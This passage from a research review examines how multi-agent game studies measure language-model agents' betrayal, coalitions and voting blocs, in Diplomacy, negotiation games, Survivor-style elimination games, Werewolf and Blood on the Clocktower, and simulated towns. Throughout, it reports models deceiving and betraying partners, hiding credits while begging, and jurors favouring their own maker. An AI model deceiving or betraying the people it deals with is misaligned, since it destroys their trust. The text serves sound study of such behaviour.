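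Researchers should therefore record the order a model first wrote as well as the one the program carried out, because an illegal attempt to support the right unit is a failed promise but not a betrayal. Three changes to the harness each made more of a small model's orders succeed: repeating the list of possible moves in a short summary, explaining support with a dozen examples, and leaving out old orders. Oddly, the explanation of support improved move orders much more than support orders. A next step is to add support for other powers' units to the list of possible orders and measure how far the betrayal rate falls.

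In *SPIN-Bench*, a model gets up to ten retries after an illegal move and loses automatically if they all fail. Yao and colleagues also tested models on basic skills before choosing which would play Diplomacy. This keeps poor play from being mistaken for betrayal, but it also limits the results to models that can handle the rules.

A legal order can also break a promise by mistake. The model may have forgotten the agreement, misread the map or left the promise out of its private summary. In *When Agents Lie*, agents write a private plan before they make a public announcement and act, so researchers can check whether a broken announcement was planned. In the games with the most deception, more than 90% were. But the choices in those games are much simpler than in Diplomacy, where more of the broken promises could be accidents. Groups of different models also interpreted announcements in incompatible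 ways, so one agent may believe it has kept its word when another believes it has been betrayed.

The harness in *Democratizing Diplomacy* already collects the information needed for a similar check, because each model records in its private summary whether it intends to honour its agreements. The second judge was given only the promises and the orders. Comparing these with the private summaries would distinguish a planned betrayal from a change of mind or a mistake.

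In one game, Kimi-K2 played France and threatened Italy with war unless it moved its armies, and Italy complied. France invaded about a year and a half later, and its private diary described one of its armies as well placed to threaten Italy, so the attack was deliberate. In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3 as Russia. It gave up Constantinople when it could still have defended itself, and offered o3 information about Italy when o3 was about to eliminate it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* concludes that Kimi-K2 bullies weak opponents and submits to strong ones. But Kimi-K2 was also playing a different country from a much worse position in the second game, and two games are too few to tell whether the opponent, the country or the position explains the change in its behavior.

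Prompts can encourage betrayal without mentioning it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* describes its basic prompts as minimal, to avoid biasing the models, yet they tell each model to "expand aggressively" and avoid holding. Later versions instruct models to support their own attacks before their allies' moves, and tell them that holding has a "0% win rate". With the most aggressive version, a small model playing France won nine games out of ten instead of three. Such prompts are useful for testing whether a model can win, but poorly suited to judging whether it is naturally loyal. O'Neill and colleagues also use a loaded term in their prompt, which calls the tool for starting a conversation "collude" and reminds agents that deals are not binding.

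In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a sustainability game announced their next actions and could attack one another. Their actions contradicted 44% of announcements when they had no permission to lie and 65% when they did. Most of the increase came from cases where an agent announced one target and attacked another, which rose from 17% to 34%.

The 44% includes agents that threatened an attack and then did not attack, so even this figure does not measure betrayal. An ally is worse off only if the agent promises peace and then attacks, or names someone else as its target and then attacks the ally. Experimenters who want a betrayal rate should count these cases separately and repeat some games with a prompt that neither permits lying nor urges expansion.

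## Language models dividing a surplus among several parties

Nobody can say in advance what each possible alliance in Diplomacy is worth, so some researchers give language models negotiations with numerical payoffs. The researchers can then measure how the parties split the gains and, in principle, compare the split with theory.

### Choices in the design

An experimenter first decides whether the parties know each other's payoffs. If they don't, a lopsided deal may come from a wrong guess about what someone wanted rather than from greed. A fixed menu of options lets a program score every possible deal beforehand, but after a free conversation someone has to judge what the agents agreed to.

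The number of rounds matters less than who makes the last offer. With many rounds, a party whose offer is refused can make a better one, but a party that always makes the last offer regains most of the power it would have with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The parties can form a coalition only if the voting rule lets them leave someone out, as majority rule does and unanimity does not.

### A negotiation with 720 possible deals

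*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts an exercise from negotiation courses. Six parties discuss a construction project, such as a sports zone on the Scottish coast. The five issues, which include the size of the government grant and the jobs reserved for union members, have three to five options each. A deal consists of one option per issue, so there are 720 possible deals.

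Each party has secret scores for the options, adding up to at most 100, and a secret minimum it needs from the deal. The company behind the project and the ministry that funds it have vetoes. A deal passes if it meets the minimums of both these parties and of at least three of the other four. In the base game, 55 deals pass, and 12 of them meet all six minimums.

The agents take 24 turns, seeing only the last six messages, and then the company makes a final offer. The program checks the parties' scores to decide whether the offer passes, without a vote. A selfish company that knew everyone's scores would pick its favourite among the 55 passing deals, so the conversation mainly serves to reveal what the others need. The prompts also tell every party to accommodate the others and to prefer any acceptable deal to none, so a balanced result is not evidence that the models are inclined to be fair.

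GPT-4's final offer passed in 81% of games and met all six parties' minimums in 33%. In the other 48% of games, the offer passed but gave one party less than its minimum, which was the payoff it would have received with no deal. This harmful exclusion occurred in 59% of GPT-4's passing deals, compared with 78% of all possible passing deals, so GPT-4 excluded parties less often than a random choice among passing deals would have. The agreement rates do not show which party lost out, which would be the most important information for a study of coalitions.

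GPT-4 satisfied every party in 90% of games with three parties, 81% with four and 66% with five. Part of this decline would occur however well the agents negotiated, because each added party rules out some deals.

The choice of prompt affected results as much as the choice of model. GPT-4's agreement rate ranged from 15% to 81% across six prompts that structured the agents' reasoning differently. Abdelnabi and colleagues then tested the other models with the structure that worked best for GPT-4.

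### Greedy parties, saboteurs and a replication

In other games, some parties had different instructions. A greedy party tried to maximise its own score while still seeking a deal. A saboteur tried to prevent a deal or, failing that, to raise its own score. It did this by isolating one party with proposals that the others might support. Depending on the game, the saboteur or the researchers chose which party to isolate.

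Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated these games with two other models. The table shows how often the final offer passed.

| Instructions | GPT-4 (original) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties compromise | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Environmental party greedy | 57% | 80% | 95% |
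| Company greedy | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Two of the company's natural allies greedy | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| All parties greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| Saboteur chooses its target | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Researchers choose the target | 58% | 70% | 85% |

Each figure comes from about 20 games, so chance could produce differences of 25 points or more. With GPT-4 and Qwen, agreement fell sharply when every party was greedy. It also fell when only the company was greedy, as expected, since the company had both a veto and the last word. GPT-4's smaller drops in the other games did not clearly recur with the other two models. With GPT-4o mini, agreement was significantly higher when there were two greedy allies or a saboteur free to choose its target, and nobody has explained why.

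Even the original drop with a saboteur may come from the scoring. In those games a deal had to satisfy all five of the other parties, whereas in the ordinary game a deal could leave any one of the four parties without a veto unsatisfied. Somewhere between 33% and 81% of ordinary games would have passed the stricter test, so the 58% and 63% in games with a saboteur may not be a reduction.

The effects on individual scores did replicate. The environmental party scored higher when it was greedy than when it compromised, and the labour union scored lower when the researchers named it as the target than when the saboteur chose. Abdelnabi and colleagues write that a saboteur whose preferences match those of the two veto parties can create "a powerful coalition" against its target. But the veto parties may simply have backed options they already liked, without agreeing to anything. To show that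 a coalition formed, a researcher would have to find that the veto parties supported anti-union options more often than they do without a saboteur, and that doing so lowered their own scores.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found several faults in the original program. Most apparent leaks of secret scores occurred because a model omitted a formatting tag and the program published the model's private notes. If the company's final offer was unreadable, the program counted its last readable offer instead. The scoring code also lowered the company's minimum by 10 points, so some passing deals may have given even the company less than the minimum stated in its prompt.

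Agreement rates were also a poor measure of negotiating skill. Mistral Small reached agreement in 80% of base games but in none of the games with another set of scores, although almost as many deals could pass in those games. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also wrote a simple procedure without a language model, in which each party in turn took the last proposal and improved randomly chosen issues for itself until it reached its own minimum. This procedure satisfied all six parties in 47% of base games, compared with 33% for GPT-4. With one of the other sets of scores, it did so in 70% of games, compared with 10% for GPT-4. Two models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 55% and 65% in the base game. Today's models are much stronger, so the base game is probably too easy to distinguish them.

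### People and models trading chips

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had people and models play the same game under the same conditions. Three players each start with ten chips of two, three or four colours. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a secret value for every other colour, between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns proposing a swap of one colour for another, and each makes three proposals. The other two players decide simultaneously whether to accept. If both accept, the program picks one at random to make the trade. Players earn the increase in the value of their chips.

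Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people, who played 144 games for real money, and then reran the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent lists the values the other players might have, removes any that contradict each acceptance or refusal, and proposes the swap with the highest expected gain. They compared each group's total gain with the most its three players could have gained without making anyone worse off.

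| | Share of the possible gain | Typical proposal |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59% with three colours | About as many chips offered as requested |
| GPT-4o | 62% with three colours | More chips offered than requested, usually accepted |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% across the versions | Similar to GPT-4o |
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% across the versions | Fewer chips offered than requested, often refused |

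People and GPT-4o therefore created about the same total in different ways. GPT-4o's generosity also meant that it often gave away chips early when it could have traded them for more later.

The groups never played each other, so the results do not show how one would do against another. A generous model might lose heavily to a Bayesian agent. Bayesian agents are ideal partners for one another because they accept every profitable offer, but people might refuse their demands, just as people refused most offers from the equilibrium agent in Mash and colleagues' voting game.

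The three players bargain but cannot choose coalitions, because each proposal goes to both of the other players and two players cannot agree to trade only with each other. With small changes, the chip game could be used to study coalitions. Suppose one player values blue chips at $0.20 and the other two value them at $0.90. Selling the first player's ten blue chips to either of the others creates a surplus of $7, and those two gain nothing by trading blue chips with each other. If players could pay any amount in cash, this would be the glove market again. The core would give the seller all $7, while the Shapley value would give the seller $4.67 and each buyer $1.17.

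In the actual game, a buyer has only $5 in green chips, which limits what any pair can do alone. The program that calculates the group's maximum gain can also account for this limit. An experimenter can check whether any two players could both have earned more by trading only with each other. If so, the outcome was not in the core.

### Prompting agents to reason about contributions

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built the Shapley value into the agents' instructions. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan helps or harms the others, and proposes to receive or pay compensation accordingly. After the task, each agent estimates its own contribution, asks for a matching share of the reward and negotiates over it.

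The simplest test is the Escape Room, in which one agent gives up 1 point to pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. The pair gains 9 points in total, and the Shapley value gives each agent 4.5, so the one who escapes should transfer 5.5 to the other. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3 consistently failed when they did not negotiate, and sometimes cooperated when they negotiated in the ordinary way. When given only the first stage of the Shapley instructions, they cooperated but often split the gain unfairly. With both stages, they came close to 4.5 each.

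Agents would also choose a split of 4.5 each if they divided equally without knowing about the Shapley value. The dilemma is also weaker than it sounds because, according to the printed payoffs, an agent whose partner goes to the door loses 1 point whether or not it helps by pulling the lever.

The formula for the second stage does not compute a Shapley value in general. It uses the contribution to the full group, $R(N)-R(N\setminus\{i\})$, in place of the contribution to each smaller group $C$. Because the weights add up to 1, the average is then just that one number:

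$$\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\bigl[R(N)-R(N\setminus\{i\})\bigr]=R(N)-R(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

In the Escape Room, if neither agent can gain anything alone, each would claim all 9 points. In the game where any two of three players can win a prize of 1, the formula gives each player zero, because the other two could win without them. Each player's correct Shapley value is 1/3.

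Hua and colleagues also had agents in six company roles develop two small programs and share a reward. They compared each role's share with a range calculated from its output of code, decisions, documents and fixes, which is again not a Shapley value. On the first task, the shares missed their ranges by a total of 25 percentage points, only slightly better than the 32 points for an equal split. On the second task, they missed by 5 points, compared with 30 for an equal split.

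These results show that agents can follow instructions to reward contributions. Only the comparison groups acted without such instructions, and they cooperated rarely or not at all. The structured prompt that raised Guo, Wu and Yiu's stability rate likewise does not show what agents do unprompted. An experimenter could test whether agents take contributions into account without being told to by giving at least three unequal players the earnings of each possible group, with no instruction to use them. Bachrach and colleagues ran a similar test on reinforcement learners, whose shares did not change when they received the Shapley values as input.

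### Simulated coalition governments

Simulations of government formation can be checked against real outcomes. *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (Moghimifar, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses six two-party coalition governments formed in Europe between 2011 and 2013. The task was to predict whether the real coalition agreement included each statement from the parties' manifestos fully, partly or not at all. Two agents debated each statement for up to three rounds, and could support it, oppose it, reword it or give way on it in exchange for something else.

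Averaged over the twelve parties, the negotiating GPT-3.5 agents scored 46.5 on a scale where 100 is perfect and random guessing gets about 30. The same model scored almost as well, 45.7, when it classified each statement without negotiating. The negotiating agents also received feedback on how well their earlier results matched the real agreement, which may account for the difference. GPT-4 supplied the correct answers by comparing manifestos with agreements, and no human experts checked them.

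*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated the negotiations that followed the 2019 Flemish election. It fine-tuned a separate copy of the open model Gemma 3 on the manifesto of each governing party: the Flemish nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. The copies negotiated for four rounds on each of 22 policy areas. N-VA's copy also served as formateur, the negotiator who drafts the agreement, with instructions to act as a neutral broker.

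Another language model compared the results of three simulations with the real agreement. It found that 9.9% of the simulated provisions appeared in the agreement in full, 35.9% appeared in part, and 54.2% did not appear. Provisions that it could trace to a manifesto matched more often than those the agents had invented.

Judging these figures requires knowing how well the manifestos alone would have matched the real agreement. In the six countries studied by Moghimifar and colleagues, 13% of the governing parties' manifesto statements appeared in the agreement in full and 45% in part. The comparison is rough because the countries and labelling methods differ, but it suggests that copying sentences from the manifestos might match the real agreement at least as well as the simulation did. Running the same check on the Flemish manifestos would show whether it does.

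Van Mulders and colleagues also scored each party's influence, giving 3 points for a manifesto commitment that survived intact, 2 for a weakened one and 1 for a contribution to a compromise. They compared these scores with the parties' seats, but not with the Shapley value or the core. The teams led by Abdelnabi, Qian and Moghimifar did not compare results from their own games with either measure. Hua and colleagues compared theirs with the Shapley value, but not the core, in the two-player Escape Room.

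The three parties in the Flemish coalition held 70 of 124 seats, and a majority requires 63. No two of them held 63 seats together, so each was indispensable to this coalition and has a Shapley value of 1/3.

| Party | Seats | Share of coalition seats | Shapley value within the coalition | Simulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 35 | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| CD&V | 19 | 27% | 33% | 32% |
| Open Vld | 16 | 23% | 33% | 28% |

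The simulated influence lies between the two predictions. When every party is indispensable, the core contains every possible split, so it doesn't narrow the prediction. A fuller calculation would include the other parties in parliament, since a partner that others can replace has less power.

N-VA's lead may also have little to do with bargaining. Its copy drafted the agreement, and the researchers had already included every party's Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, in the formateur's prompt. In early tests with an untuned model as formateur, the moderate parties did better even though the indices were the same. Having each party's copy draft the agreement in turn would show how much influence comes from drafting it.

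Both simulations fixed the governing parties in advance, so neither tested which coalition would form. Testing that would require an agent for every party in parliament and a formateur that chooses among possible partners, who could refuse. The election should also be more recent than the model's training data, because a model trained on text about the 2019 Flemish government could name the right partners without negotiating.

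## Alliances and voting blocs in elimination and hidden-role games

The Flemish simulation fixed the coalition's members before the talks began. In elimination games, players choose their own allies and vote one another out until only one or a few remain, so most alliances have to end. Hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Avalon and Blood on the Clocktower assign players to secret teams, and the question is whether teammates can find and protect one another. Votes therefore have to be interpreted differently in the two kinds of game, since voting against an ally may be good play in an elimination game, while two Werewolves may vote alike only because the rules gave them the same goal.

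### Elimination games with a jury

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) adapts the television show *Survivor* for language models. Seven different models play each game under anonymous labels.

1. In random order, each player picks another for a private conversation.
2. Each player makes a public pitch for staying in the game.
3. Each player votes in secret to eliminate someone and gives its reasons. The player with the most votes leaves, and a random draw breaks ties.
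4. All seven players, including those already out, update their memory of the game.
5. After five such rounds, the last two players make a final pitch and the five eliminated players vote for the winner.

Murphy gives each model $i$ a skill $\lambda_i$ and assumes that it wins a game with probability

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j},$$

where the sum runs over the seven players. In 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 came first with an estimated skill of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3 Codex with 2.86. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with 14% for a player no better than the others.

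This ranking counts only who wins, so it does not show which models make good allies. A model that protects an ally until the final and then loses by three votes to two gets no more credit than one eliminated in the first round.

lechmazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark* puts eight models in each game and rates them by their full finishing order. In each round, the players make one short public statement, rank the others as private partners, exchange three short private messages in pairs and vote in secret. When two players remain, the six eliminated players vote one of them out. Among 24 models from early 2025 or before, GPT-4.5 Preview scored 6.68 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning scored 6.66. Each score has an uncertainty of about 0.3, so the two were effectively tied. Newer models have since overtaken both.

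The benchmark also reports a "buddy betrayal rate", which is how often a model betrays someone it has talked to in private. But two players who talk privately may not have formed an alliance, since one may have turned the other down. The rate will also make models that last longer look more treacherous, because they vote when fewer players are left. If $k$ players remain and a player has talked privately with $m$ of the others, a random vote falls on one of those $m$ with probability $m/(k-1)$. This is 14% for a player with one partner when eight players remain. With three players left, a player that has talked privately with both of the others has to vote against a "buddy".

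A better measure would count only votes against players the model had made an explicit promise to, and compare that count with random voting in the same round. lechmazur also ran a version without private messages. Comparing who votes with whom in the two versions would show how much private messages matter.

### Jurors who favour their own maker

Murphy also examined final votes in which the two finalists came from different companies. Jurors from the same company as a finalist were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for it than other jurors were (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The estimates were 15.7 points for OpenAI's finalists, 10.4 for Google's, 7.5 for xAI's and 3.7 for Anthropic's. Murphy describes the effect as concentrated among the first three, but only OpenAI's estimate differs significantly from zero. The data do not show that Google's or xAI's models favour finalists from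 their own company more than Anthropic's do.

The players could not see which company had made each model. Models from one company may like the same style of argument, or they may have become allies earlier in the game. Differences in skill could also make OpenAI's jurors seem to favour their own maker. OpenAI's models took the top four places, so if its jurors are the best judges of play, they would tend to vote for those models. Murphy's analysis adjusts for how popular each maker's finalists were, but not for the skill of individual finalists or jurors.

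Showing the final pitches to models that did not play in that game could separate these explanations. Any preference that remains cannot come from an earlier alliance. Rewriting all the pitches in one style would then test whether jurors respond to the wording.

The preference affects the ranking whatever its cause, as Murphy acknowledges. The scoring assumes that a model's skill is the same whichever models it plays with, but a finalist may do better when more of the jurors share its maker.

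### So Long Sucker

In 1950, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley, Mel Hausner and Martin Shubik designed a game about unenforceable alliances. *So Long Sucker* (De Carufel and Jerade, 2024) sets out its rules. Four players each start with chips of their own colour, seven in the original version. On each turn, a player places a chip on a pile or starts a new one. If the chip matches the one beneath it, the player of that colour captures the pile, discards at least one of its chips and moves next. Otherwise, the player who moved usually chooses the next player from those whose colour is not in the pile. A player with no chip to play is out unless someone donates one, and the last player left wins.

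Since players do not control when they will move again, only a deal can guarantee a capture. In one of De Carufel and Jerade's examples, Yellow is short of chips. Red asks Yellow to make a harmless move and pass the turn to Red, so that Red can capture a pile. In return, Red promises Yellow the yellow chip in that pile. Yellow has to act first, and the rules don't require Red to keep its promise.

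Every alliance in the game must end, but players do not strictly have to lie. Two players can agree to cooperate until the other two are out and then compete. Ending the alliance is a betrayal only if a player does it earlier than agreed, so experimenters need to record the terms of each agreement.

*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a web page by the developer of an online version of the game, reports on 162 games from January 2026 played by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. Gemini sometimes offered to keep an ally's chips in an "alliance bank", then declared the bank closed and kept them. The page also reports that GPT-OSS won most of the short games and Gemini won 90% of the longest, and concludes that deception becomes more effective as games grow more complex.

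The numbers do not support so broad a conclusion. A later version of the page lowers Gemini's win rate in the longest games from 90% to 70% without explaining the change. All the win rates for those games are multiples of ten, so they could come from as few as ten games. The 237 "gaslighting phrases" are all uses of four stock expressions, including "look at the board" and "as promised", which an honest player would use too. People who tried the online version reported that models lost track of who held which chips, so some broken promises may have been mistakes.

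In the 16 of 162 games where all four players were copies of Gemini, no player mentioned a bank, and the players often talked about taking turns. The developer infers that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits weaker players. Another possible explanation is that copies of one model settle on the same plan more easily. The page also cites the copies' even win rates, about 25% each, as evidence for the developer's inference, but four identical players must average 25% however they behave.

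The later version adds 605 completed games in which one person faced three models. The people won 88.4% of them, though they finished only about a tenth of the games they opened. Gemini won 3.7% of its games against people, so its success against other models predicted its results against them poorly.

### When betrayal is part of the task

A model told to be the last survivor must eventually turn on its allies. Suppose three players remain, and A expects to win 40% of finals against its ally B and 70% against C, even with an angry B on the jury. Keeping its promise to B would lower A's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. In a log from the Elimination Game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave this kind of reason for dropping its closest ally, who would have been too strong in the final. Such a betrayal is sound play under the rules, but weak evidence of how the model would treat a partner elsewhere.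 Betrayals in Diplomacy are hard to interpret for the same reason when the prompt urges expansion.

Betrayals that lower a player's own chance of winning are more informative. Experimenters can also change how many players may win. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) includes a game called Dead Last, in which six players vote one another out until three remain. The three then share 100 points if they all propose the same split, so allies can win together. With discussion, 40% of finals ended in an agreed split, compared with 2% without it. Running the same game with one winner and then with several, with the prompts otherwise unchanged, would show how much of the betrayal comes from the rules.

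### Teams that the rules assign

Reinforcement learners played hidden-role games before language models did. In *Hidden Agenda* (2022), trained crewmates voted for the impostor more often than chance. Later studies tested language models on Avalon, a game in which a secret minority tries to sabotage the group's missions. AvalonBench (Light et al., 2023) had them play each side against scripted bots. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* later found that the largest reasoning models played Avalon well but that smaller versions distilled from them did much worse.

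Much stronger models now play the more complicated Blood on the Clocktower. The evil players know one another, and their leader, the Demon, kills someone every night. Each day the players vote on whom to execute, and the good team wins by executing the Demon. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games in which copies of one model played the good team and copies of another the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, was rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, from February, which corresponds to winning 92% of their games.

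In one game, Astra's Demon pretended to be an Investigator, a good player who learns who might be evil. A teammate whose power did not depend on staying alive privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them then confirmed that the teammate had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and evil won. In another game, a player who would inherit the Demon's role joined the calls to execute him. She also persuaded the others that they should execute the Saint next if the game continued after his death. The Saint is a good player whose execution would make evil win. The Demon used his last words to support her plan.

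Votes and accusations alone would make these teammates look like opponents, so an experimenter also needs their private messages to tell whether they protect each other. The ratings also do not isolate teamwork, because they combine it with bluffing and deduction, and because copies of one model may coordinate well only because their reasoning is similar. Putting two different models on the same team would test that explanation.

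He and colleagues directly measured votes against teammates in a six-player Werewolf game with two Werewolves. The ten models they tested were older or smaller than those in the Clocktower games. The table shows results for four of them, along with the result expected from random voting.

| Model | Villagers' votes against a Werewolf | Werewolves' votes against their partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 0% |
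| GPT-4o | 76% | 3% |
| Gemma3-12B | 59% | 13% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16% | 36% |
| Random voting | 39–43% | at most 25% |

The smallest model voted against its own partner more often than chance. It was probably confused about who was on which side, rather than making a clever sacrifice like those in the Clocktower games, because it also did worse than chance at finding Werewolves.

Win rates are a weaker measure of teamwork because they depend so much on the opponents. GPT-5-mini's Werewolves won 89% of games against other models and 37% against its own Villagers. Mirakhor (2026) found a related problem in more than 8,700 games of *Among Us*, another hidden-role game. Ratings based on wins reflected how well crewmates detected impostors but not how well impostors deceived. Mirakhor therefore asked the players at fixed points in each meeting what they believed, which lets researchers measure deception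 separately.

Teammates can also give themselves away by behaving alike. He et al. had GPT-5-mini write itself a strategy guide from the rules of Werewolf. The guide recommended voting for someone early to see who defended them. When the Werewolves had the guide, both Werewolves called for such votes on the first day in 95% of games, and the Villagers cast 82% of their votes against the Werewolves. The Werewolves' win rate fell from 37% to 18%.

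Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* reports the largest of these experiments, with 90,720 games between nine models. Three of the four players receive the same word, and the impostor receives a related one. The players describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. Impostors won between 27.8% and 69.0% of games, depending on the model. Players that knew about their team did worse than those that did not. The abstract gives no reason, but players that know their teammates could coordinate visibly, which is how the Werewolves were exposed.

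Fu also drew a network of who voted with or against whom. More central players had more influence on the result, with a correlation of about 0.87. Both measures probably use the same votes, and this overlap may account for some of the correlation. A player who usually votes with the majority will be well connected and usually on the winning side. Recalculating the correlation after shuffling the votes would show how much of it comes from this overlap.

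### Telling a bloc from coincidence

Two players who vote at random among $k$ survivors choose the same target with probability

$$\frac{k-2}{(k-1)^2},$$

because there are $k-2$ players whom both can vote against. This is 14% with seven players, 19% with five and 25% with three, so agreement rises during a game even if nobody cooperates.

Shared evidence raises it much further. If one of seven players makes a poor pitch and each of the others votes against it 70% of the time, any two of them will agree in about half of such votes without having made a pact. To allow for this, let $p_{ir}(t)$ be the probability that player $i$ votes against $t$ in round $r$, given only the public evidence, and let $A_{ijr}$ be 1 if $i$ and $j$ vote alike and 0 otherwise. Over $R$ rounds, their excess agreement is

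$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Bigl(A_{ijr}-\sum_t p_{ir}(t)\,p_{jr}(t)\Bigr).$$

With language models, an experimenter can estimate these probabilities by removing the private messages and asking each model to vote many times from the same position. Private messages can also contain evidence, so a second set of replays should keep the facts that players shared and remove only their promises.

He et al. made a simpler comparison by replaying whole games without discussion. In their version of *Survivor*, 78% of ballots named the player who was then voted out, compared with 62% without discussion. Random voting would give 55%, which is high because the player with the most votes is always the one who leaves. Discussion therefore accounts for 16 of the 23 points above chance. This does not prove that players formed alliances, since one persuasive speaker can unite the votes. After a player called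 for a vote against someone, 65% of the others' next votes followed the call, compared with 24% by chance.

The rate at which agents keep declared alliances should also be compared with chance. In *Survivor* and Dead Last, He and colleagues counted a declaration as kept if the speaker's next vote spared the ally, which a random vote would do 73% of the time. GPT-5-mini spared its ally in 98% of 322 cases, well above chance. Qwen3-1.7B did so in 83% of cases, but there were only 18, too few for the difference from chance to mean much.

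*Multicultural Spyfall* (2026) measures unity within assigned teams by the entropy of their votes. For four players, the entropy is 0 bits if all vote for the same person, 1 bit if they split evenly between two people, and 2 bits if each picks someone different. Low entropy can come from imitation as well as from a plan. In a word-guessing game, He and colleagues saw copies of Qwen3-1.7B repeat one player's accusation word for word. The accusation happened to be right because the copies' weak questions had forced the hidden opponent to reveal itself. Researchers should therefore report how often united teams pick the right target, and compare teams of copies with mixed teams.

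A log from *Agent Island* shows that players themselves can misjudge a bloc. Five players were left, here called F, P, Q, X and Z. X had agreed with both P and Z that they would not vote against each other. Q noticed that P and X used nearly the same phrases in their pitches and accused them of coordinating. X, P and Z then voted Q out. If all five had voted at random, there would have been a 3% chance that these three agreed on a target, but a 25% chance that some group of three or more did. A shared vote is therefore much stronger evidence of coordination if the researcher names the suspected bloc before the vote, for instance from its pacts.

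Q was right about the wording, since P had openly said it had agreed with X on a voting criterion. F went further and blamed X, P and Z for all three votes against Q in the previous round. Z had publicly said it voted against someone else in that round, but F still voted against Z for belonging to the bloc.

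## Groups that form in large simulated societies and markets

In a game with seven players, a researcher can name a suspected voting bloc in advance and work out how often it would appear by chance. This is much harder in a simulated society. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and some simulations contain hundreds or thousands of agents and may run for weeks. A simulated society also has no fixed prize and no list of what each group could obtain, so the researcher has to decide what counts as a faction.

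Similar messages are weak evidence of a faction. Agents may write alike because they have found that cooperating benefits them, because their prompts give them the same goals, or because they are repeating what they have just read.

### Project Sid

*Project Sid* (2024), a report by Altera AI, describes simulations of language-model agents in the video game Minecraft. Its best-known result comes from a single run with 500 agents. Twenty of them were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, and were strongly motivated to convert others. Another agent counted as a convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". The number of converts was still rising after two hours.

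The number of converts could not fall, because agents remained converts once counted. An agent that complained about the Spaghetti Monster would also have counted as a convert. The run shows that words spread from 20 appointed preachers to other agents, but it doesn't show that converts helped one another or avoided non-converts.

Prompts also shaped the division of labour in villages of 30 agents. Strategists appeared only in villages whose goal was to be martial, and curators only in those whose goal was to be artistic.

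An experiment on taxes gives better evidence of influence. Twenty-five agents paid about 20% of their possessions into a common chest, while three others argued for or against the tax. Halfway through, the agents voted on changes to the law. In one run where the three opposed the tax, the rate fell to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell to 9%. When the three supported the tax, payments rose. When the researchers kept the old law in force, payments stayed the same. The majority followed whichever side the three argued for, which suggests that they were persuaded rather than acting on a common interest.

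### Five worlds with different models

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The agents had to earn credits to stay alive, and could pass laws with 70% of the vote. All five towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The table combines the paper's figures with crime counts from a blog post about the study, also titled *Emergence World*, by Emergence AI, which made the simulation.

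| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

These figures describe one representative run per town, but the makers report that other runs ended in broadly the same way. In most of the deceptions, agents begged for credits while hiding the ones they had. Claude's figure excludes 11 deceptions that were part of experiments the agents had announced.

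The towns differed greatly, but there is little evidence of factions in any of them. Akkil and colleagues measured social ties as the share of the 90 possible one-way relationships that agents ever declared. Gemini's town had the highest share, at 48%, compared with 36% in Claude's. But the declarations did not have to be mutual, and agents could also label each other "rival".

Claude's agents cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour. Ten copies of an agreeable model would vote this way without any pact, so the agents need not have formed a bloc.

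The Grok agents made about 25 explicit offers to trade something for a vote and offered five bribes. Akkil and colleagues checked the records of all five towns and could confirm only two vote trades, one of which ended with a refund, and no completed bribes. Counting offers would therefore greatly overstate the number of coalitions that formed.

The prompts also encouraged some behaviour that might look spontaneous. One agent was instructed to use resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals", and another to manufacture conflict. Akkil and colleagues report that the two Claude agents in the mixed town formed a self-organised research programme. The evidence is a post in which one of them cites four earlier papers from the town, including one by the other. This is weak evidence of a bond between them, because every agent's prompt describes science as the "richest calling" in the town.

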